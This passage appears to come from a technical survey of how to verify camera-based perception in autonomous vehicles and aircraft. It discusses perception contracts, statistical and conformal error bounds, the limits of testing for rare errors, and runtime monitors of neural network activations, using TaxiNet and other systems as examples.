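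In ten of the 40 cells, the network's outputs for some training images violated the requirement, even though it had been relaxed near the centre. No contract can satisfy both conditions in these cells, because a correct contract must exclude outputs that the network has produced. The tool's contracts for these cells cover only the safe examples, so they describe what a better network would have to do.

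Astorga and colleagues then tested the contracts on 800 new simulated drives. In the 30 cells without unsafe training images, contracts for the relaxed requirement classified 99.9% of outputs correctly. An output counts as correctly classified if it is safe and the contract allows it, or if it is unsafe and the contract forbids it. The score therefore measures how well the contract separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, not how often the network conforms to the contract. A bad network could score high if the contract forbids its unsafe outputs.

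A contract can catch errors that a test drive would miss. In one image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road and heading towards the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the controller treats the car as being in the left one and does not steer back. At low speed this does not violate the requirement, so a test that checked only the car's behaviour would pass. The output still violates the contract, because the same mistake would be unsafe at a higher speed.

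### Landing an aircraft by narrowing the scope

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) start with a conformance target, such as 90% of outputs inside the contract, and fit sets just large enough to reach it. They then calculate everywhere the vehicle could go if the outputs were anywhere in those sets. If it could leave its safe corridor, their algorithm splits the starting states into smaller groups, drops the conditions under which the network does worst, and fits a new contract to the rest. The scope shrinks until the proof succeeds or the algorithm finds starting states from which the vehicle fails.

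They applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point. The system finds known points on the runway in the image and computes the aircraft's position from them. The conditions were ambient brightness and sun angle. After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded for a reduced range of conditions. The algorithm had removed most of the darkest and brightest settings, as expected, but also a patch with nearly normal brightness in which glare from the sun washed out the runway. In a darker patch, the same sun angles helped by making up for the weak light. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects.

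The aircraft stayed inside its corridor in all 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, but left it eight times in ten landings under the excluded ones. The safety theorem does not explain the success under the permitted conditions, because it requires the contract to contain every output, and the contract contained only 92.4% of those in the data used to fit it. In the 30 landings it contained 98.6%, which left 410 outputs outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. One aircraft flew outside its calculated reachable region, although it remained within the wider corridor.

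An output outside the contract is not necessarily dangerous, because the aircraft may be well inside its corridor at the time, or the next few estimates may correct the error. But the safety argument then depends on how often such outputs occur and whether they cluster, and the theorem covers neither. The problem is greater in a second case, a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its network was so sensitive to the conditions that Li and colleagues lowered the target share of outputs inside the contract to 70%, and the final contract contained 72.4% of the sampled outputs. All 20 test flights within the permitted range of fog and light stayed in the calculated region, with about 94% of outputs inside the contract.

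In later work, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) require the system to approach its target as well as stay in a safe set. Every perception output their contract allows must keep a Lyapunov function decreasing, where the function is a quantity that falls as the system nears its target. For visual landing, this proves that the aircraft converges on its approach path, provided the network conforms to the contract. They also used the method to find suitable conditions for landing, with images from rendered simulations and Google Earth.

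### Weakest assumptions for TaxiNet

Engineers can derive a contract without any data from the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for the taxiing aircraft. It models the aircraft's controller and motion as a transition system, which in the simplest version has three positions across the taxiway and three headings. The controller can command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right.

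They first confirm that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates take any value and work backwards from each failure to the estimates that made it unavoidable. Forbidding those estimates gives the weakest assumption under which the aircraft is safe. They prove that the complete system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy this assumption.

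This assumption can depend on the whole sequence of positions and estimates so far. To get requirements that engineers can test one image at a time, Păsăreanu and colleagues extract slightly stricter rules from it, in the same form as M(x). One rule covers an aircraft between 2.7 and 8 m right of the centre line and pointing more than 11.66° further to the right. It accepts three of the nine possible estimates: the correct position and heading, the correct heading with the aircraft wrongly placed near the centre line, and the correct position with the aircraft wrongly shown as pointing roughly straight ahead. Each of these makes the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. If the network makes both mistakes at once, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

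When the aircraft is equally far to the right but pointing straight ahead, six of the nine estimates are acceptable, because going straight is also safe. The project's industrial partner uses such rules to help work out what to require of the network.

The derivation doesn't involve the network, so engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. It is also fast. For a network with 303 possible outputs (101 positions times three headings), a laptop took 82 seconds to compute an assumption stated only in terms of the estimates.

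The weak point is again f. In the coarse model, the aircraft starts on the centre line pointing straight ahead and nothing disturbs it, so it stays safe if the network always gives estimates that make the controller go straight, whatever the camera shows. This is the blind network from the lane example. With it, a real aircraft would drift off in a crosswind.

### Grounds for conformance

Some safety proofs assume that perception is correct instead of using an error bound. This is equivalent to a contract that permits only the true value as output in each state, which in the lane example is M(d) = {d}. Correctness is then easy to prove because the offset halves at each step, but no camera and network satisfy this contract. Astorga et al. and Păsăreanu et al. both use perfect perception as a first check, since a controller that fails with perfect estimates needs repair before anyone considers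 the network. An analysis that stops there doesn't show how much error the controller can tolerate, and the proof may not hold if the estimate is off by a few centimetres.

Anyone who replaces perfect perception with a wider contract needs evidence that the network stays within it. Most of the work above tests this by taking images whose true state x is known and checking whether the network's output lies in M(x). This requires an independent record of where the vehicle was. Hsieh and colleagues suggest GPS or another accurate sensor, and Astorga and colleagues suggest test areas with built-in position sensors. Their own conformance tests, and those for the landing aircraft and the drone, used simulated images, so the figures are evidence about a simulated camera.

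Imperfect conformance has practical consequences when engineers use a contract in reverse at runtime to infer which states could have produced an output. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used this approach to land a quadcopter safely. A similar method by Miao and colleagues prevented violations in 33 of 45 previously unsafe simulated driving scenarios, and they suggest that conformance failures may explain the other 12.

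Tests establish conformance only for the images tested. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye rely on smoothness to extend the result to other states. They assume that the dynamics are known and that neither the images nor the network's response to them changes abruptly as the vehicle moves. The error at a training position then limits the error at nearby positions, and the controller has to keep the vehicle close to the training data. They believed this was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system.

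The attempt to calibrate TaxiNet like a thermometer used the same reasoning. The lane example needs far fewer photographs because the contract tolerates larger errors. Suppose the error changes by at most 2 m per metre of offset and is at most 0.5 m in photographs taken at offsets of −1, 0 and 1 m. Every offset in the lane is within 0.5 m of one of these, so the error is at most 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 m everywhere in the lane. This equals the limit for the whole lane when nothing pushes the car sideways. Three photographs would therefore establish conformance for every offset, in that light and on that stretch of road.

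As with TaxiNet, the limit of 2 m per metre is hard to justify, and more photographs cannot justify it. LaneNet's mistake on the three-lane road shows how such a limit can fail. When the network misses a lane marking, the software assigns the car to a different lane. If the network misses a marking only at offsets around half a metre, its errors on the pictures taken at 0 and 1 m will be small, but the car may steer the wrong way between those offsets.

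## Statistical soundness: replacing the proof with samples

An engineer who can't rule out errors between her test photographs can still use them to estimate how often errors occur, by treating the conditions e as random. Soundness required x ∈ γ(h(c(x, e))) for every e in scope. The weaker claim is that the output is wrong with at most some small probability when e comes from the mix of conditions the vehicle meets in use. To estimate this probability, she needs real images for which she knows the true state, but not a definition of the camera or a list of the conditions that affect an image.

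### TaxiNet's confusion matrix

Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet with 11,108 labelled images. They counted how often the network reported each class for each true class, which gives a confusion matrix. The matrix for heading follows.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (class 0) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
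| Left (class 1) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right (class 2) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimated probability. The estimated probability of a correct report is 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%, when the aircraft points straight ahead, but only 51.6% when it points right.

These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. At every step, the model draws a reported position and heading from the two matrices, looks up the controller's command and moves the aircraft. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then computes how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn more than 35° from the taxiway's direction.

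With the published probabilities, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead has about a 7% chance of leaving the taxiway within nine steps and a 9% chance of turning too far. Over 29 steps, these chances rise to roughly 21% and 25%. A run ends at its first failure, so the two chances can be added, and the aircraft fails in nearly half of 29-step runs. In this model, an aircraft with perfect estimates would never leave the centre line, so all of the risk comes from perception errors.

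A set-based analysis of the same aircraft could only conclude that failure is possible. The probabilities let an engineer compare two networks that can both fail, and PRISM answers a query covering 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. It is this fast partly because the model is simplified. The model treats errors in position and heading as independent of each other, uses the same heading probabilities at every position, and draws each report independently of the previous one.

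### Errors without examples

In 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, the network never reported "right", so the model's heading table gives that error a probability of zero. The error would be serious because, near the centre line, the controller would usually respond by turning the aircraft further left, which the model counts as a failure in a single step.

An error with a true probability of one in a thousand would leave no trace in 2,101 independent images about 12% of the time, so its absence is weak evidence that it can't happen. The usual way to express this is an upper confidence bound. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no such error in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

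p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 2,101, the bound is 0.0014 per reading. At that rate, the chance of at least one such error in 100 independent readings is 1 − (1 − 0.0014)¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no errors at all to an error in about one in eight runs of 100 readings.

The matrix for position has eight more zeros. The class furthest to the left has only 398 images, so the bound for each of its two zeros is about 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that the network makes no blatant errors such as mistaking left for right, but their matrix shows a few. The network put the aircraft on the wrong side in eight of the 5,997 images in the two classes next to the centre. This rate of 0.13% is close to the rate that we can't rule out from the heading table.

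They knew that point estimates "can be off by an arbitrary amount" and used a second tool, FACT, to compute confidence intervals for the probability of failure. FACT couldn't get beyond three steps in two hours. They also had to leave out outcomes with zero counts, though they acknowledge that each should have had its own parameter. In the one case they could analyze both with and without these outcomes, the intervals hardly differed.

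That result is unsurprising for TaxiNet, whose observed errors are so frequent that a rare extra one adds little. The result would be different for a network good enough to use. If a network made no errors on the same images, its matrix would have zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, and the point-estimate model would give a failure probability of exactly zero. All the risk would then come from the entries that the analysis leaves out.

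### Confidence in the model and probability in the world

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give each probability an interval from the start. They divide the states into tiles and the possible estimates into classes. Write pᵢⱼ for the true probability that perception reports class j in tile i, and [aᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ] for the interval in the model. As far as perception goes, their definition of statistical soundness then amounts to

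Pr(aᵢⱼ ≤ pᵢⱼ ≤ bᵢⱼ for all i and j) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability refers to the draw of the data. With δ = 0.05, if many teams each gathered their own data and built their own model, at least 95% of the models would contain the real system.

A perception contract has to contain every output, so one bad image refutes it, whereas a statistically sound model has to contain the *frequencies* of the outputs, including any wrong ones.

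The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals. The upper end is the probability at which a count as low as the one observed would be rare, and the lower end is the probability at which a count as high as the one observed would be rare. In TaxiNet's heading table, the 95% interval for a single entry runs from 66.4% to 68.6% when the count is 4,748 out of 7,035, and from 3.5% to 5.3% when it is 91 out of 2,101.

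A model checker then looks for the worst case. At each step it may choose any probabilities within the intervals, and any movement that the model allows from somewhere in the tile, so as to make failure as likely as possible. (The name for such a model is an interval Markov decision process.) The result is a number 1 − β such that the model is safe with at least that probability. For the real system this gives a nested guarantee:

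Pr over data [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is how often the vehicle is safe, and the outer one is how confident the engineer can be in the inner claim, given that it came from a finite sample. With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 70% of runs are safe. More data would allow a smaller δ or narrower intervals, but it wouldn't make the vehicle safer.

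Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that must come within 2 units of a target without hitting a wall. They gathered 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles. The verified chance of success was at least 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point near the target. In later trials with a verified lower bound of 58%, the agent succeeded in every run across four batches of 1,000.

So the bounds were true but very loose. Much of the looseness came from the tiles, because the model has to allow every movement that is possible from anywhere in a tile. In a separate comparison, the bound rose from 3.6% with tiles one unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide, although the agent was the same. (The bounds of 69% and 84% also came from half-unit tiles, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

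The second test used Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The verified chance of success was 99.91% from each of the two starting states that the paper names. In both, the car is already near the top and moving at or close to full speed. By the benchmark's standard equations, it would reach the goal within four steps even at full reverse throttle, so neither figure depends on the network's estimates.

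### Gaps between the theorem and the algorithm

The theorem assumes that the model is statistically sound, but in several places the published procedure falls short of delivering such a model.

As written, the algorithm creates an interval only for estimates that occur in the data, so unseen estimates get probability zero, as they did in TaxiNet. Mountain Car has 100 observations per tile, so an estimate with a true probability of 1% has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being missing from any given tile. Where it is missing, the model excludes the true probabilities and is not sound. A simple repair is to give each missing estimate an interval from zero to about 6%, based on the paper's own settings. But the model checker could then give every unseen error a 6% chance at every step, and the verified bounds would fall.

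The algorithm also divides the allowance δ among the estimates within each tile, but not among the tiles. Each tile on its own is right with 95% confidence, which permits errors in up to 50 of Mountain Car's 1,008 tiles on average, but the definition requires all tiles to be right at once. Dividing δ by the number of tiles as well would raise the limit for an unseen estimate from 6% to 12%.

A third gap, which is not statistical, is that the procedure works out where the vehicle can go next from only the corners of each tile. This is enough if no point inside the tile leads to a more extreme result, but a neural controller may issue a different command there. Peper and colleagues did check that the model covered all of their recorded runs, which is good evidence for those runs.

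More data and more careful accounting would close all of these gaps, and none of them is an objection to statistical soundness itself. They do show that a claim made "with 95% confidence" needs to be checked as carefully as any other step in a proof.

### Taking the model somewhere new

Peper and colleagues also ask whether a model built in one environment still holds in another. They start with a uniform belief about how often each estimate occurs in each tile, update it with data from the new environment, and compute how much of the updated belief lies inside the old intervals. If the model allows a certain estimate between 20% and 40% of the time and it occurs 80% of the time in the new data, almost none of the belief will lie inside that interval.

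In the simulated task, the score was between 65% and 78% when the environment had not changed. It was zero in ten environments with a strong bias in the estimates, where the agent's success rate had dropped to between 2.5% and 50.5%. These were easy cases because the bias was at least 2.45 units, more than the target's radius. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, where a user would most need the test, because they couldn't say for certain whether the model still applied.

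The score for the whole system is the median over tiles, because some tiles had so little new data that the minimum would have been uninformative. But a median of 70% means only that half of the tiles score at least 70%, and the rest could score zero. Suppose low sun blinds a camera on 40% of a taxiway. The median can stay the same even though the model is wrong for every position in the glare. The theorem for new environments requires the model to be valid as a whole, which a median can't establish.

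### Conformal prediction

Confusion matrices require a small number of classes, whereas conformal prediction works directly with distances and angles. It requires no assumptions about the network or how its errors are distributed.

The engineer takes N images that the network has not trained on, records the size of the network's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 95% bound from 99 images, she takes the 95th smallest error. If the next image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In general, for a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, *b* is the error in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

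If γ(z) is the set of states within *b* of the estimate z, then

Pr(x ∈ γ(h(c(x, e)))) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the soundness condition with "for every x and e" replaced by a probability.

The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the N + 1 errors is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property, but the frames of a video generally don't. If the engineer calibrates in the afternoon and keeps driving until dusk, the newest image is more likely than the others to have a large error, so its rank is no longer uniformly random.

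The 95% is also an average over several things, including the calibration set. With 99 independent images, the true coverage of the bound will usually be between 90% and 98%, and the engineer can't tell where in that range it falls. The basic conformal guarantee averages over this uncertainty, while the nested guarantee keeps it separate.

Coverage is also averaged over states. Of TaxiNet's 11,108 images, 1,027 (9.2%) show the aircraft in one of the two outermost positions on the taxiway. A predictor could therefore have 90% coverage on these images and be wrong about every aircraft that is about to leave the taxiway. TaxiNet is less accurate at the edges. It reports the right position for 84% of images from the centre, 36% from the far right and 25% from the far left. Păsăreanu and colleagues think this is because its training concentrated on aircraft that follow the centre line.

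Geng and colleagues respond by dividing the states into regions and computing a separate bound for each. They expect errors to depend on the state, for instance because images blur at high speed. They search for regions whose bounds add as little uncertainty as possible to the later safety analysis. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) applied the first version of the method to Mountain Car. The later version adds a model racing car with a laser scanner and two-dimensional regions. In both systems, the computed sets of states that the vehicle might reach were much smaller than with bounds that vary only with time.

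Regions reduce the averaging, but coverage within a region is still an average over its positions and over all weather conditions. Each region also needs enough images of its own. Coverage at every position would again require a limit on how fast the error can change between neighbouring positions, and nobody has such a limit for a camera and network.

### Whole runs as samples

A safety claim covers a whole run, and the frames of a run are not exchangeable. One solution is to bound each time step separately and add up the chances of failure. For a 95% guarantee over 200 steps, each step's bound must hold with probability 99.975%. The ranking argument then needs at least 3,999 recorded runs, because with fewer runs even the largest observed error ranks too low to serve as the bound. Geng and colleagues note that the resulting bounds are often too wide to be useful.

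The alternative is to treat each run as one sample and record only its largest error. Runs that start independently under the same conditions are exchangeable, whatever happens within them, so 19 runs are enough for a 95% guarantee. The bound is the largest error in any of those runs. More refined versions weight steps differently, so that one difficult moment doesn't loosen the bound for the whole run.

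Nineteen runs count as 19 samples for this purpose, even if they contain a hundred thousand frames. The guarantee also allows the error to exceed the bound in one run out of twenty.

The Markov chain also draws each report independently of the last, but errors in successive frames can be correlated. Suppose a controller recovers from isolated errors and loses the taxiway only after five wrong reports in a row, and 1% of images produce a wrong report. If the errors are independent, five in a row will occur about once in ten billion images, or once in 32 years at ten images a second. If the errors instead come from glare that lasts ten seconds and returns every 17 minutes, the error rate is still 1% and the confusion matrix is the same, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway every 17 minutes.

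Assuming that errors are independent can overstate the risk. If errors cluster, the chance of at least one error in 100 readings is lower than the 13% calculated earlier. The assumption understates the risk when the controller can tolerate single errors, as engineers design controllers to do.

### Where the samples come from

All of these methods assume that the test data are drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in use. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption, along with the assumption that the distribution stays fixed, and call relaxing them "a challenging but important task".

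Even a change in the proportion of bright to dark images can invalidate an error rate. In the test by Watson and colleagues, TaxiNet gave the right heading class for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. On a test set with nine bright images for every dark one, its accuracy would be 87.5%. An airport that used it only on winter evenings would get about 54%, even though the network and the taxiway were unchanged and the test set had included dark images. An engineer can guard against this by reporting each condition separately and relying on the worst figure, but this again requires a list of conditions, which can include only those she has thought of.

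Sampling has one advantage over a surrogate in that it can include conditions nobody has listed. A surrogate shows glare only if it has a parameter for it, while a random sample of real journeys includes glare, raindrops and worn paint in their natural proportions. The sample still misses conditions that are too rare to turn up or that first appear after sampling ends.

The closed loop adds another difficulty, because the network's outputs affect which images come next. If a careful pilot steers while the camera records, most images will show the aircraft near the centre line. Once the network steers, its errors carry the aircraft to positions that the pilot seldom visited. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, with a simulated taxiing robot whose permitted commands depend on conformal sets of possible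 states. Their calibration data come from a system without those restrictions, so the images follow a different distribution from those the restricted robot encounters. If the two distributions matched, the safety guarantee they wanted would follow easily. They suggest collecting new data with the restricted system, recalibrating and repeating, but leave to future work whether this gives the guarantee. Each recalibration changes the robot's behaviour again, so the process may not converge.

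### One error in a million

Suppose all these premises hold and an engineer wants 95% confidence that her network errs on fewer than one image in a million. By the formula for unseen errors, she needs about three million independent images without an error. If one error turns up, she needs about 4.7 million images in total.

At ten images a second, collecting three million takes 83 hours of driving, but consecutive images are nearly identical. If the light and the surroundings stay the same for about a minute at a time, 83 hours contain only 5,000 separate situations. The engineer can then conclude, with the same confidence, only that fewer than one minute in 1,700 contains an error.

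One in a million is also a weak requirement for a system that takes ten images a second, because it allows an error every 28 hours on average. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did the same calculation at NASA for conventional flight software. They took a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission as typical of life-critical systems. At ten inputs a second, this allows a failure rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A system that just met the requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. To establish any of these rates with 95% confidence, the test would have to run without failure for three times as long.

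On their scale, any system that fails more than once in a thousand hours has low reliability. A network with one error in a million images makes about 36 errors in a thousand hours, so it would have low reliability if every error counted as a failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts, such as fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to the error rates of an experimental program as its programmers removed bugs, and found that the program would reach the required rate after the 23rd bug was removed. Finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. This shortcut looks even less promising for a network, because retraining can introduce errors on images that the network used to get right. Strictly speaking, three million images tested before retraining are evidence only about the old network.

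Redundancy can also lower the error rate. If two networks with separate cameras each err once in 100,000 images, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once only once in ten billion images. But independence is a claim about joint errors, which are too rare to observe. Confirming their rate directly would take 30 billion images. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Independence is also hard to believe when both cameras face the same low sun.

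A computer can run a network on stored images far faster than real time, but this helps less than it seems to, because somebody has to collect the images and establish the true state for each. Butler and Finelli note that checking the answers often takes longer than running the program. A fleet of cars can collect billions of images, but the true states must still be established separately. If human labellers are wrong about one image in a thousand, an engineer can't use their labels to measure an error rate of one in a million, because nearly all the disagreements between the network and the labels will be the labellers' mistakes.

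This is an old problem in software engineering. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, and also recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

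The most extreme of these figures may be stricter than a perception network needs, because Butler and Finelli count every wrong output as a system failure, and a taxiing aircraft or a car in its lane usually survives one. Under a perception contract, only outputs outside the permitted range count as errors, and the controller may tolerate some of those too. The network may then need an error rate of only one in 10,000 or 100,000, which tests can establish. But whether that rate makes the vehicle safe depends on how the errors cluster, and evidence about that has to come from whole runs. To show directly that fewer than one run in a billion fails, an engineer would still need three billion runs without a failure.

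### Whether this is the achievable kind of guarantee

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees, because nothing stronger is available. They regard a deterministic guarantee, one that excludes failure altogether, as infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. Conventional software can at least be "possibly perfect", in the sense that a careful team might have removed every fault. They doubt that this applies to any learned model for a real-world task, because its failures are too easy to find. The guarantee they propose has the form

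Pr(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where the error rate refers to the distribution of inputs in operation. They concede that it is weaker than a deterministic guarantee. Their own route to it adds a monitor that compares each input with past cases, and they leave the derivation that would combine its parts into this formula to future work.

They are right that this kind of claim is feasible. TaxiNet already has enough data to support claims about error rates of a few per thousand, which no theorem about its weights could establish. Sampling also doesn't require the missing definition of the camera, since an engineer can draw from c without being able to write it down.

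The bound provably holds with the stated confidence if the data are independent draws from the operating distribution. Nobody can prove that condition, because it concerns weather, traffic and journeys that haven't happened yet. The statistical approach therefore replaces an unproved premise about the camera with an unproved premise about sampling. The new premise is easier to investigate, since engineers can compare new data with old and may notice when they differ. But it is also easier to overlook, because it is seldom written into the formula and a 95% confidence level looks the same whether or not the premise holds.

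Bensalem and colleagues also define the error rate with a function that assigns a correct answer to every input. No such function exists for the pedestrian hidden behind the lorry, because the same image occurs with and without her. They classify such errors as ones that training cannot reduce. A statistical guarantee includes them in ε. If someone is standing behind one parked lorry in 500, a network that always outputs "no pedestrian" for such images is wrong on 0.2% of them, which meets a requirement of 1%. The same network fails the set-based definition. An engineer who relies on error rates has to notice the problem herself, because the rate doesn't distinguish an occasional misreading from a danger hidden from the camera.

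## Checks on the abstraction while the system runs

An engineer who knows that a network errs on 1% of images doesn't know which images those are. A runtime guard tries to find them during operation by accepting or rejecting each output as it arrives. A rejected output becomes "unknown". Since γ(unknown) is the set of all states, a rejection is never unsound, so the soundness of the guarded network depends only on the images that the guard accepts:

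if the guard accepts c(x, e), then x ∈ γ(h(c(x, e))), for every state x and all conditions e in scope.

Even a network with known errors could meet this condition if the guard rejected all of them. The vehicle then needs something safe to do when a rejection leaves it without a description. Stopping is an option for an aircraft on a taxiway but not for one about to touch down.

### TaxiNet's guard

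Păsăreanu and colleagues built a guard for TaxiNet from its mistakes. They ran the network on 5,554 labelled images and recorded the values of 160 neurons in its last hidden layers, along with whether each output was wrong, meaning off by more than 1 m or 5°. A learning program then searched for combinations of neuron values that occurred only with wrong outputs. One of the resulting rules combines eight inequalities, and the network was wrong on all 755 images that satisfied them. In operation, the guard rejects any image that satisfies one of the selected rules.

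The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images in the main set and rejected the other 1,983. The table gives the share of images for which TaxiNet reported the right class.

| True class | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Heading straight | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Heading left | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Heading right | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Far left of the centre line | 25.4% | 30.3% |
| Near left | 36.8% | 43.9% |
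| Centre | 84.2% | 90.9% |
| Near right | 65.8% | 62.8% |
| Far right | 35.6% | 42.2% |

Most classes improved, but the near-right class got worse. The guard rejected 407 images in that class, although TaxiNet had the correct position in 353 of them. TaxiNet may have had the wrong heading in many of those 353, since the rules look for errors in either position or heading. The guard caught six of the eight images in which TaxiNet put the aircraft on the wrong side of the line.

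The accepted outputs are still not sound. Their average errors are 1.07 m and 6.39°, so some must exceed the tolerance of 1 m and 5° that the rules were meant to enforce. TaxiNet reported the wrong heading class for 3,333 images, and 2,190 of those passed the guard.

The aircraft is still safer in the model. When the model uses the published probabilities for accepted images, the aircraft's chance of leaving the taxiway within 29 steps falls from about 21% to 14%, and its chance of turning too far falls from 25% to 13%.

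When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, each image independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection. The probability of ten rejections in a row is then 0.179¹⁰, so the chance of an abort in a 29-step run is about one in a million. But a second photograph taken a moment later from almost the same place will probably have the same glare. If a rejected image always led to nine more rejections, the aircraft would abort at 17.9% of its steps and almost never complete 29 of them. The true abort rate is somewhere between these extremes, but the published data do not show where.

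### Comparing activations with the training data

Unlike TaxiNet's rules, which describe mistakes the network had already made, a novelty monitor needs no examples of mistakes. It records how the network's neurons respond to the training images and warns when a new image produces a different response.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor for a layer of units that each output zero or a positive number. Each image switches some of these units on and leaves the rest off. The monitor stores the on-off pattern of every training image that the network classified correctly, sorted by class. In operation, it checks whether the new image's pattern is among those stored for the class the network reported. It may also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few units.

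They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits and misclassifies 119 of 10,000 test images. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Units allowed to differ | Warnings | Warnings about misclassified images | Misclassified images without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

The loosest setting gives few false alarms but misses 100 of the 119 errors. The strictest setting catches most of the errors but also gives 684 warnings about correct outputs.

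Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, stored ranges instead of patterns. Their monitor groups similar training images within each class and records the lowest and highest value of each neuron for each group. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects an image whose values lie outside every box for the reported class. The check takes less than a millisecond per image. They also found that networks often assign nearly all the probability to one class even for kinds of images that were not in their training data, so a simpler test that rejects low-confidence outputs would miss many of these images. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a general algorithm that covers both on-off patterns and ranges.

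Cheng and colleagues give a "sure guarantee" that any pattern their monitor reports as unseen did not occur among the correctly classified training images. Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor never rejects an image it was built from. They also show that every rejection is justified once no further image of a known class would enlarge the boxes.

These guarantees hold because the stored set over-approximates the responses to known images. Over-approximation is safe in program analysis because the analyst is describing everything that could go wrong. Here the set describes what is normal, so enlarging it lets more errors through. To guarantee safety, the set would have to be so small that every image in it has a true description, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that an image inside a box may still belong to a different class.

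A monitor of this kind can, however, check an assumption that a proof about the network depends on. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* records the range of neuron values that the training images produce in one late layer, and the differences between neighbouring neurons. A verifier then proves a property for every combination of values in that range. For the Audi network, the verifier proved that the output is never to steer far left when a second network classifies the road as bending right, but it could not rule out steering straight ahead. The proof assumes that the neuron values stay within the recorded range, which the car can check for every image because it computes the values anyway. The car has no such check on whether the second network classified the bend correctly.

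Later monitors use data from more than one layer or image. *TRIM* (2026) uses activation statistics over time to monitor a network that detects objects in laser scans. It addresses a weakness of confidence scores: a missed object may leave no detection to score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies several kinds of monitor to vision-based landing.

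### Acting safely for every compatible state

Instead of deciding whether an output is true, the system can work out which states could have produced it and choose an action that is safe in all of them. A perception contract M, which gives the outputs that perception may produce in each state, can be read backwards for this purpose. The preimage of an output z is

M⁻¹(z) = {x : z ∈ M(x)}.

If the real camera and network conform to M, the preimage always contains the true state. Let x be the true state and z = h(c(x, e)) the output. Conformance means z ∈ M(x), so x ∈ M⁻¹(z) by the definition of the preimage. An engineer can therefore use M⁻¹(z) as γ(z).

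Suppose that in fog a network's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead may be up to 10 m too short or 20 m too long, so M(d) = [d − 10, d + 20]. If the estimate is 50 m, the true distance could be anywhere from 30 to 60 m, and the car should brake as if it were 30 m.

Miao and colleagues turned this into a general method. They assign each state a risk, pick the riskiest state in the preimage, and give the controller the output that perfect perception would produce there. Their safety theorem has three premises:

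1. The network conforms to the contract.
2. The controller is safe with perfect perception.
3. Any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

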